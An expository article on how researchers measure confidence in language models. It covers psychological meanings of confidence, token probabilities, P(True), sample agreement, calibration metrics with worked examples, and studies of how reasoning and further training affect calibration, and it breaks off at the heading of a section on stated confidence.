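# Measuring self-confidence in language models: token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement across samples

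## What self-confidence can mean, and what can be observed in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text will continue. When a user asks a chatbot a question, the model builds an answer from these predictions, one word or part of a word at a time. The answer tends to read smoothly whether it is right or wrong, so people who rely on these systems want some indication of how confident the model is in it. To gauge this, researchers read the probabilities that the model computes for its words, ask it to state its confidence as a percentage, ask it the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back, or observe whether it answers when it is allowed to decline.

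Such an indication is useful whether or not machines have minds. If answers scored at 90% are right nine times in ten, a nurse or a programmer can tell which answers need checking. But Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, observe that developers of these techniques often give honesty as their goal. These developers want a system that reports its internal state faithfully, which requires the score to measure something the model actually has. Philosophers dispute whether models have any confidence to measure.

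Self-confidence is also hard to measure because the word covers several different things, even in people. A student may be sure of the date of a battle, and a climber may believe she can manage the next stretch of rock. A test that detects the student's kind of confidence might miss the climber's.

### Five meanings of self-confidence

Credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is nearly certain that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club* has a credence of perhaps 0.95 in that proposition. Keeling and Street describe the usual view, on which credences are real mental states that, together with a person's desires, cause and explain what the person does. Economists often treat them instead as constructions from a person's choices. On either view, a credence need not be about the person who holds it. In *The future of metacognition research*, Katyal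 and Fleming (2024) give the example of being more or less confident that Manchester United will win the Premier League, which is confidence about football. Doubt is self-doubt only when it is about one's own thinking or action.

Decision confidence does have such an object. It is an estimate of the probability that the answer one has just given is correct. Fleming and Daw, in *Self-evaluation of decision-making*, write it as

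z = P(a = d | X, θ, m)

where z is the confidence, a is the choice, d is the true state of the world, X is the evidence inside the person's head, and m and θ are a model and its parameters, which link that evidence to the world. A visit to the optician gives an everyday case. A patient who reports that the letters look blurred does not think that the world has gone blurry; the report is about the patient's own eyesight. Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, uses this example and describes the change as one from a world-centred to a self-centred frame of reference.

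In ordinary question answering, a person's credence in an answer equals their confidence that they answered correctly. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that Fincher directed the film, who then answers "Fincher", should also put 0.7 on having answered correctly. The two numbers differ when the answer did not come from the belief. People who do fast laboratory tasks sometimes press the wrong key and know it at once. Their credence about what was on the screen has not changed, but their confidence in their response is close to zero. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual part of the brain guess well above chance about what is in front of them, but are poor at judging which guesses were good. Fleming and Daw explain both cases by supposing that a person has two correlated samples of evidence, one used to make the choice and one used to judge it. On their account, people evaluate their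 own answers with the same kind of computation they use to evaluate somebody else's, using their own action as a clue.

Fleming reports two objections to the view that decision confidence tracks correctness. A visual illusion that biases people's choices often biases their confidence too, and people can be more or less confident in choices that have no right answer, such as which of two paintings they prefer. Some psychologists therefore propose that confidence reflects how likely a person would be to make the same choice again if they faced the same problem many times. An experimenter can measure something similar in a language model by giving it the same problem many times, with no memory of the earlier attempts.

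Self-efficacy is a person's belief, before attempting a task, that they can succeed at it. The term comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who was trying to explain why quite different treatments for phobias work. Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, distinguishes an outcome expectation, the estimate that a behaviour will lead to a certain result, from an efficacy expectation, the conviction that one can carry out the behaviour. A person who fears snakes may accept that handling one under guidance would cure the fear, yet doubt that they could pick it up. Efficacy expectations vary in magnitude (how hard a task the person feels able to do), generality (how far the feeling extends beyond the task at hand) and strength (how well it survives bad experiences). Bandura holds that, given the necessary skills and incentives, these expectations largely determine which activities people take up,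 how much effort they spend and how long they persist when things go badly.

Commitment is readiness to submit an answer when one could abstain, or to keep it when somebody objects. A quiz contestant who locks in "Fincher" with money at stake shows commitment without naming a percentage. Researchers who work with animals depend on this kind of behaviour because a monkey cannot fill in a rating scale. *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals* (Kepecs and Mainen, 2012) defends it as a way to study confidence without self-report. In one experiment described in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. A correct judgement earned a reward and a wrong one earned nothing, but on some trials the monkey could take a "sure bet", a smaller but certain reward. Fleming warns that taking the sure bet is not secure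 evidence of doubt, because an animal could solve this task by tracking how unclear the dots are, without estimating its own performance.

General self-confidence is a stable trust in one's own judgement and abilities across many tasks. *Formation of global self-beliefs in the human brain* (Rouault and Fleming, 2020) distinguishes the "local" feeling of confidence in a single decision from the "global" estimates that people form of their skills. The two levels influence each other. In an example from Katyal and Fleming, a student struggles with one question in a physics exam, lowers her opinion of her aptitude for physics, and becomes less likely to choose the subject again. There is reasonable evidence that people have a stable level of general confidence. According to Fleming, a person's average confidence stays recognisable across tasks and sessions, more so than their skill at telling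 right answers from wrong ones.

Self-confidence is easy to confuse with self-trust and self-esteem. *On Being Confident* (Haas, 2018) quotes the philosopher Carolyn McLeod's definition of self-trust as "an attitude of optimism about our own competence and moral integrity", which includes a moral element that confidence in one's abilities lacks. Self-esteem is an estimate of one's worth as a person. Carr's *Self-trust and self-confidence* reports the philosopher Trudy Govier's argument that self-trust is enough to secure self-esteem, but a person can clearly be competent and think little of himself, or be incompetent and vain.

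Carr uses "self-confidence" more narrowly than people usually do. It always concerns a particular act, which the agent intends to do, wants to do well by standards that other people also apply, and believes he or she will do well. A homeowner who fears making a mess of some flat-pack furniture lacks self-confidence in this sense, though it would be odd to say he distrusts himself. This is close to what Bandura means by self-efficacy. Carr considers someone who strongly believes she will do just well enough more self-confident than someone who weakly believes she will do exceptionally well. In Bandura's terms, he gives strength more weight than magnitude. A single percentage could reflect either, unless the question fixes the standard of success.

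### Where the meanings come apart

A person can be sure of a fact and still doubt her ability. She may be certain that Fincher directed *Fight Club* but expect to do badly in a quiz on 1990s films. Bandura's distinction is the practical version of this, in which a patient firmly believes in a treatment but has no confidence that she can go through with it.

Commitment can also differ from belief. Conversation gives people reasons to present more or less confidence than they have. Fleming notes that someone who wants to sway a group may gain by overstating it, and a barrister can press a case she privately thinks weak. Commitment and belief can differ without deceit, too. In an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, a student should write down her best guess even if her credence in it is only 0.2. If each wrong answer loses several marks, she should leave the question blank even at a credence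 of 0.6. Commitment depends on the stakes as well as the belief, so anyone who infers the belief from the behaviour needs to know the stakes.

General self-confidence can also differ from confidence in particular answers. *Low self-esteem and the formation of global self-performance estimates in emerging adulthood*, a study of young adults, found that participants with low self-esteem consistently underrated their performance. They still seemed to notice when they were doing better or worse, even without feedback, but the evidence for this is weak because it rests on the absence of a significant difference. Haas argues that someone can be a confident person and still be very uncertain. His example is a lover who knows that his earlier relationships failed and has reason to expect the same again, but enters the new one confidently. If Haas is right, no set of probabilities about particular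 propositions amounts to this kind of confidence.

### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Keeling and Street describe the steps. The model first turns each input token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. A series of processing blocks then revises these lists to reflect how each token relates to the others in the text. A final layer converts the result into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means that the token is more likely to come next.

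These scores can be any real numbers, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If sᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a positive number that the user or the operator sets. Suppose that the input is "Who directed Fight Club?" and, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary holds only the three tokens "David", "Quentin" and "Sofia", with scores of 4, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At a temperature of 2 they flatten to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and at 0.5 they sharpen to 0.98, 0.02 and less than 0.01. The order never changes. Adding the same amount to all three scores changes nothing either, since only the differences between scores matter to softmax.

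A program produces text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random, weighted by these probabilities. If it draws "David", the program appends it to the question and runs the model again on the longer text, which may now yield "Fincher". Another run on the same question may yield "Quentin" and then "Tarantino". As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the token with the highest score approaches one.

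The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If "David" has a probability of 0.84 and "Fincher" after "David" has 0.99, then "David Fincher" has about 0.83. The product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. In an example from Keeling and Street, a sequence of fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each has a probability of roughly 0.000014, although each word is likely. Programs therefore usually store the logarithms of probabilities and add them, which avoids numbers too small to represent.

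The model learns to score tokens during training by predicting them in a very large body of text. The less probability it gave to the token that actually occurred, the larger the penalty, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that penalty. The probabilities are therefore primarily estimates of how text continues.

### Four signals

A signal here is any observable quantity proposed as a measure of a model's confidence. The question about *Fight Club* shows how the four most important kinds work.

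Token probability is the probability a model gives to a token coming next, given the text so far. A researcher asks a question whose answer is "David Fincher", reads off the probability of "David" after the question and of "Fincher" after "David", and takes high values as a sign of confidence in the answer.

In a variant of this signal, P(True), the researcher asks the model whether the answer is true. The researcher enters "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and treats a probability of 0.75 for the token "True" as 75% confidence.

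Stated confidence, also called "verbalised confidence", is the number or phrase a model produces when asked how sure it is. If a model replies "75%" to "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", its stated confidence is 75%.

Sample agreement is the share of answers that match when a question is put to a model repeatedly and each answer is sampled independently. In Keeling and Street's example, a model that names Fincher in 95 of 100 runs has a confidence of about 95%. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its confidence is about 40%.

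Observed choices are what a model does when it has an alternative to answering, or when someone disputes its answer. A researcher can tell the model that it may reply "I don't know", or respond to the answer "David Fincher" with "Are you sure?" and see whether the model keeps its answer.

All of these quantities depend on the experimenter's choices. The wording of the prompt, the answer scale, the temperature, the number of samples and the rule for deciding whether two answers are the same can all affect the result, and together they make up the elicitation protocol. For example, a higher temperature makes the sampled answers vary more, which reduces their agreement even though the network is unchanged. Some researchers look for traces of confidence in the network's internal activity rather than in its output, an approach that Keeling and Street treat separately from the techniques above.

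A signal's resemblance to one meaning of confidence is only a starting point for interpreting it. P(True) resembles a credence because it concerns a proposition, and an option to abstain invites commitment. But a percentage given by a model can concern different things, depending on the question. "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" is about a film, "How likely is it that the answer you just gave is correct?" is about an answer, and "Could you answer a question about this film?" is about an ability. A results table may well list all three percentages as "confidence".

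### Scoring a signal against correct answers

Most studies judge a signal on questions with known answers. They record the model's answer and confidence for each question, then compare the confidence with whether the answer was right. Researchers look for two properties in the signal, and it can have either without the other.

The first property, calibration, is the match between confidence and accuracy. A signal is well calibrated if 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

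ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − mean confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. Zero is the best possible value.

The other property is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

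The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an answer has probability p of being right gets the best expected score by reporting exactly p, so there is no incentive to exaggerate.

Suppose a model gives three right answers, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones, with confidence 0.7 and 0.5. Mean confidence is 3.5 / 5 = 0.70 and accuracy is 3 / 5 = 0.60, so this signal is overconfident by 0.10 on average. The AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes six pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.19.

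The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped, even when the model stays the same. With all five answers in one group, it is 0.10. If the answers at 0.8 and above form one group and the rest another, the gaps are 0.15 and about 0.27, and the ECE rises to 0.22. With each answer in its own group, it is 0.38. Five answers are far too few for a real ECE, but grouping also affects the ECE in larger sets, so ECE values from two studies are comparable only if both studies grouped their answers in the same way.

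Now change the scores and leave the answers alone. The table gives the ECE for a single group throughout.

| Scores | Right answers | Wrong answers | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 5/6 |
| All lowered by 0.1 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 5/6 |
| All raised by 0.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 5/6 |
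| Same five scores, highest on the wrong answers | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.6 for everything | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1/2 |

Lowering every score by 0.1 removes the average overconfidence, and raising every score by the same amount doubles it. The AUROC stays at 5/6 both times because it depends only on the order of the scores, which a uniform shift preserves. The scores in the fourth row have the same mean confidence and single-group ECE as the original scores, but a user who trusted the high ones would be wrong every time. A signal that assigns 0.6 to every answer is perfectly calibrated here but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

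Psychologists make the same distinction in people, between bias (a tendency to give high or low confidence ratings) and sensitivity (how well ratings track performance). They also use the AUROC to measure sensitivity. Katyal and Fleming point out that a general tendency to high or low confidence doesn't affect the AUROC, but performance on the task does. This limit also applies to language models, so a difference in AUROC between a strong model and a weak one, or between an easy test and a hard one, may have little to do with self-assessment. A standard correction in psychology divides a person's sensitivity in judging their own answers by their sensitivity in the task. According to Katyal and Fleming, even that ratio can rise when people simply use higher ratings.

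### Tests for a stand-in

Katyal and Fleming also warn that once a field has settled on a convenient task or metric, it can end up studying the metric instead of what it was meant to measure. This danger is considerable with language models because all the signals produce tidy numbers. Researchers should therefore use more than one kind of test on any signal they use to measure self-confidence.

A measure of self-confidence should agree with other signals. If a model states 95% confidence that Fincher directed a film but names three different directors across repeated samples, at least one of the two signals is not measuring its confidence in Fincher. Agreement is most informative between signals produced in different ways. For a one-token answer, sample agreement at a temperature of 1 is an estimate of the token probability, so a match between the two is not independent confirmation.

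A model's confidence should predict correct answers, which is what calibration and AUROC measure. This test is the most useful for anyone who has to act on the answers, but also the easiest to misread. Overconfident people are still confident, and on Carr's analysis a person's belief that she will do well needs no justification to count as self-confidence. A poor AUROC may therefore mean that a model has confidence but that it is a poor guide to correctness. Good calibration does not establish that a model has confidence either, because, as researchers cited by Keeling and Street concede, a model could be well calibrated simply by imitating a well-calibrated person.

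Self-confidence should guide behaviour. Credences are usually understood to help explain what people do, and in Bandura's account self-efficacy affects whether they try and how long they persist. By the same standard, a model with a low confidence score on a question should be more likely to abstain, check its work or accept a good objection. If the score changes but the model's behaviour does not, users may still find the score useful as a warning, but it does not play this guiding role in the model.

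Finally, the signal should concern the model itself. Some questions are hard for everybody, so a signal that only tracked how obscure a question is would predict errors quite well. Such a signal would be high for "Who directed *Fight Club*?" whichever model was answering, because the film is famous. To rule this out, a researcher has to show that the signal predicts this model's successes and failures better than an outside observer could from the question alone. How much a failure here matters depends on which meaning of self-confidence is at issue. A credence about *Fight Club* is a belief about a film and can be genuine without containing any information about the believer. Self-efficacy, however, is a belief about what one can do oneself, so a signal that would be the same for any other model cannot measure it.

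## The view that token probabilities are the model's confidence

On this view, a researcher can read a model's confidence from the same probabilities that produce its answer. A model answers "David Fincher" because its final layer gives "David" a high probability. A person who rates her own confidence has to judge her state of mind and put it into words, and she can make a mistake in either step. Reading a token probability requires neither. Token probability is also graded, so it can differ between models that give the same answer. One model may give "David" 0.84 and another 0.51, yet at a very low temperature both will answer "David" almost every time. Keeling and Street cite researchers who liken such models to two students who choose the same exam answer with different degrees of certainty.

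A second argument for this view comes from how models are trained. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average when the probabilities match the true frequencies. If "David" follows a certain kind of text 84% of the time, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving it a probability of 0.84. Training therefore rewards calibration, but only about how text continues. Defenders of the view must also claim that a suitable prompt can turn a question about what is true into a question about what comes next.

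### Four scores from the same probabilities

A multiple-choice prompt gives the simplest score. The prompt labels each possible answer with a letter, and the researcher reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. Every answer is then one token long and can be written only one way.

When the model answers in its own words, the researcher can use the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. To offset the penalty on long answers, many researchers take the nth root of this product, where n is the number of tokens. For a question x and an answer y, the result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

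length-normalised probability = (p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁))^(1/n)

For "David Fincher", whose whole-answer probability is 0.83, the length-normalised probability is 0.91.

P(True) takes a second step. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled an answer from a model, showed the model the question again together with that answer, and asked whether the proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". The probability of the option for "True" is the score. Later studies usually divide it by the total for both options:

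P(True) = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False))

These scores correspond to different meanings of confidence. The probabilities of rival answers resemble credences spread over several possibilities, such as 0.83 for Fincher, 0.11 for Tarantino and 0.04 for Coppola. P(True) concerns one answer the model has already given, so it is closer to decision confidence. The match is only approximate, because a model in Kadavath and colleagues' set-up cannot tell its own tokens from someone else's. That may matter little if Fleming and Daw are right that people judge their own answers with the same kind of computation they apply to other people's. Self-efficacy concerns tasks not yet attempted, so neither score measures it. Kadavath and colleagues trained a separate predictor for that.

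### How well the scores work

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four models ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The probabilities that the largest model gave to lettered options were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples. It got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which the largest model chose too rarely even after seeing examples. As they point out, an ordinary multiple-choice question only requires a model to compare the listed options. A high probability for "(B)" may therefore mean only that B is a better answer than A or C, rather than that B is likely to be true.

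They measured P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, sentence completion and programming. Without solved examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped further, though less for long answers such as programs. Answers from small models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model did the judging. A model may find its own answers harder to judge because they are close to the boundary of what it would accept.

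In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked whether P(True) is worth the extra step when the other scores don't need one. He tested five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions. A program computed the score of each listed option, chose the option with the highest score, and rescaled the scores to add up to 1, so the models did not write answers. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

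| Model | ARC: length-normalised | ARC: whole answer | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: length-normalised | TruthfulQA: whole answer | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
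| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

On ARC-Challenge, P(True) separates right from wrong answers best for the top three models. If Qwen2.5-7B answered only the half of the questions with the highest P(True), it would get 12% of them wrong, against 15% with whole-answer probability and 36% with the length-normalised version. On TruthfulQA, whole-answer probability does best, though it needs no second query. The error rate is 26% with that score, 35% with P(True) and 39% with the length-normalised version. Phalod suggests that asking the model to judge its own answer may catch shaky reasoning but miss a falsehood that the model produces fluently. He offers this only as an interpretation, since the two tests differ in many other ways.

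The columns in this comparison are not always based on the same answers, because the whole-answer rule sometimes chooses a different option from the length-normalised rule. The two weakest models got only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, which is close to guessing among four options, so their scores there are weak evidence about self-assessment. In some settings, P(True) improved the AUROC but made the calibration worse.

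### From tokens to propositions

Even if the scores predicted errors perfectly, a deeper problem would remain, because the probabilities are assigned to tokens, while credences are degrees of belief in propositions. Keeling and Street argue that inferring one from the other requires a "bridge principle", a rule for how the two correspond, and they examine three candidates. Suppose a researcher asks a model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and finds the following probabilities for the next token.

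| Yes | yes | Sure | No | probably | all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The simple bridge principle equates the model's credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.62. Choosing that token is arbitrary, because "yes" and "Sure" affirm the proposition just as well.

The additive principle fixes this by adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens, which gives 0.62 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.75. Adding up the negative tokens in the same way gives a credence of 0.15 that Fincher did not direct the film. The two credences add up to 0.90, but credences in a proposition and its negation should add up to 1. The remaining 0.10 is on "probably" and on tokens that neither affirm nor deny anything, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke".

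The normalised principle leaves those tokens out and divides the total probability of affirmations by the total for affirmations and denials: 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.15) = 0.83. Keeling and Street reply that this leaves out too much. "Triangle" expresses no view about Fincher, but "probably" does, and if "Yes" counts because of what it means, "probably" should count too. But then there is no obvious way to combine the 0.05 probability that the model gives to the word with the degree of belief that the word conveys.

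A defender can answer that the choice often makes little difference. If "probably" counts as a full affirmation, the credence is 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84, and if it counts as a full denial, the credence is 0.75 / 0.95 = 0.79. Any other weighting gives a credence between these two. The range would be too wide to be useful if "probably" had a probability of 0.40, but researchers can prevent that with a prompt that allows only two replies. Researchers already use the normalised principle. Phalod adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True" and of "False", with and without capitals or a leading space, then divides the total for "True" by the sum of both totals.

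Keeling and Street also object that the probability depends on how the question is worded, which this reply does not address. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" ask about the same proposition, but a model can give "Yes" a different probability after each. If the credence is one number, the researcher needs a reason to prefer one wording. The natural remedy is to average over many wordings, and a defender might add that people's reports also vary with the wording. Keeling and Street answer that a more complicated method would need its own argument that its result tracks a credence.

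The effect of the prompt varies. Phalod measured P(True) with two prompts, one of which presented the task as an audit. On ARC-Challenge, the AUROC differed by at most 0.026 between them. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.62 with the audit prompt, a weak signal, and 0.55 with the other, barely better than chance. The small differences on ARC-Challenge do not show that the scores themselves were stable, because the AUROC stays the same when all the scores shift by the same amount.

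### Length and wording

Free-form answers make this problem worse. Kadavath and colleagues expected good calibration only when the model could see the options, because otherwise one answer can take many forms, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Suppose a model gives 0.45 to "Washington", 0.45 to "George Washington" and 0.10 to "John Adams" as complete replies. The two replies that name Washington total 0.90, but a researcher who looks up only the one the model wrote will find 0.45. Adding detail to the reply lowers its probability further, even if the model has no doubt about who the first president was.

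Length normalisation removes the penalty for long answers, but the result is no longer a probability. Suppose the probabilities of "David", "Quentin" and "Sofia" are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the right surname follows each with a probability of 0.99. The length-normalised scores for the three directors are 0.91, 0.33 and 0.20, which add up to 1.44, so they cannot be coherent credences. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives Fincher 0.63, whereas rescaling the whole-answer probabilities gives him 0.85. Averaging in the surnames, which were almost certain given the first names and carried no information about who directed the film, pulled the three scores closer together.

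This flattening may help explain why the length-normalised score did worse than the whole-answer score in eight of the ten comparisons in Phalod's study. However, the study used answer options written in advance, and the result could change where answers vary greatly in length.

A defender can avoid both problems by adding up the probabilities of every reply with the same meaning, as the additive principle does for "Yes" and "Sure". But Keeling and Street note that infinitely many sequences of tokens can affirm a single proposition, so for free text researchers can only estimate the total from samples.

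### Further training and written reasoning

The argument from training applies best to a model that has only learned to predict text. Chatbots go through further training, often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards responses that people rate highly. This training need not preserve a match between probabilities and frequencies. If raters always prefer one reply, the model gets the most reward by giving that reply nearly all the probability.

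Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained in this way looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. With two options, that change turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. This suggests that the training had exaggerated the differences between options without destroying the information in them. But it also makes it harder to read credences from the probabilities, because they depend on which temperature is chosen. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice. A researcher who prefers 2.5 because it makes the probabilities accurate has used the right answers to decide what the model believes.

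Written reasoning has a larger effect. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the more than 15,000 questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects. They asked for the letter alone in one prompt, and for at least three steps of reasoning followed by the letter in the other. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in all seven models. Accuracy also rose, which could justify some extra confidence, but the probability rose more for wrong answers than for right ones.

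The clearest evidence comes from the questions on which a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning. Accuracy on those questions is the same in both conditions, so only the confidence can differ. The ECE rose in every model, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Over all questions, it rose in five of the seven models and fell slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy had improved. The effect may therefore be weaker in larger models, but two models from one company are too few to show this.

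Fu and colleagues attribute the rise to the way the model generates text. By the time it chooses a letter, it has already written an argument for that letter, so the letter is the obvious continuation whether or not the argument is sound. In one case, a model had to say which of four items was not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrote that bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, was a symptom, but then correctly chose bradycardia as the exception. Although its reasoning contradicted this answer, the answer's probability was about 10 percentage points higher than when the model had answered directly.

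Probability theory makes the problem precise. If q is the question, r is a piece of reasoning and a is an answer, then

P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

where the sum runs over everything the model might write before answering. A researcher who reads the probability of the letter after one piece of reasoning gets P(a | q, r), when a credence in the answer should correspond to P(a | q). Suppose that a model argues for B in 70% of runs and for C in 30%, and that each time it gives 0.99 to the letter it argued for and 0.01 to the other. Every run displays 0.99. The probability of B over all runs is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. The model's uncertainty has moved from the letter to the choice of argument, where a reading of the final token will miss it.

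Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found the same saturation in newer models. They gave five open-weight models three sets of mathematical word problems, and computed the scores separately for the tokens of the final answer and for the whole response, including the reasoning. Qwen3-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model, got 4.2%, 19.0% and 2.8% of the problems in the three sets wrong. The ECE of its answer tokens was 0.042, 0.190 and 0.028, exactly what a score of 1 for every answer would produce. P(True) reduced the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.17 to 0.10 on both of the easier sets, but for Qwen3-4B-Instruct it was almost as saturated as the answer tokens.

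Averaging the token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower ECE than averaging over the answer alone in all 15 combinations of model and test. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to small differences that accumulate as a response gets longer, with the average tending to rise if the final answer will be right and to fall if it will be wrong. This fits the idea that the uncertainty has moved into the reasoning, but the ECE figures are weaker evidence than they look. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averaged score had an ECE of about 0.05 on the two easier test sets, where the model got 82% and 83% right, and 0.46 on the hardest, where it got 35% right. A constant score of 0.8 would have had a slightly lower ECE on all three.

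They also tried to expose the hidden uncertainty by switching off randomly chosen parts of the network. They kept the response fixed, recorded the probabilities of the answer tokens, and repeated this several times. Each pass still tended to favour one token strongly, but different passes could favour different tokens. A score based on this disagreement had the lowest ECE on the hardest problems for all five models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.15, compared with 0.62 for the answer-token probabilities. The method needs about five passes to give a stable score. The researchers also chose how much of the network to switch off separately for each model and test, so some of the gain may come from this tuning.

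An easier remedy is to recalibrate. The researcher fits a curve from the model's scores to its actual accuracy on questions with known answers, then uses the curve to correct later scores. As few as 50 questions made a substantial difference in Ma and colleagues' experiments, and on the hardest set the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's answer tokens fell from 0.62 to 0.06. But a curve fitted to Qwen3-4B-Instruct on one of the easier sets raised Llama-3.1-8B's ECE by 0.46 when applied to it on the same set. Correction also cannot separate answers that all have a score of 1, so it can only assign them the model's average accuracy. The corrected score may be just what a user needs, but it is the researcher's estimate of how often the model is right, and the model's own probabilities contribute to it only to the extent that they vary.

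Saturation is a problem for the probability of the final answer in particular, and reasoning models can still be better at indicating confidence in other ways. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models expressed better calibrated confidence than comparable models without reasoning training in 33 of 36 settings.

### Who can see the probabilities

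These scores require token probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models do not always provide. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, warns that support for settings varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models. The details come mostly from developers' posts on the company's forum, which are weaker evidence than documentation. A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models have never returned log probabilities, starting with the first, o1-preview. Another, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message that developers can expect from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that those two models did return log probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not when the output had to follow a fixed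 format. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI now recommends, return them.

Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that developers could see the log probabilities of Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI, the company's cloud service. Users have since reported losing them. One user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests for log probabilities from previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until the day of the post and then failed. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, could get none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. These reports do not show whether the change is a fault or a policy, so Google may restore the feature.

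When a company withholds a model's token probabilities, outside researchers have only the text that the model writes. Ma and colleagues used only open-weight models because they needed access to the probabilities and to the network itself. No model in their study or in Phalod's has more than about eight billion parameters. Nobody outside the companies that run the strongest systems yet knows whether those systems' answer tokens are equally saturated.

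## The view that the model's own statement is its confidence

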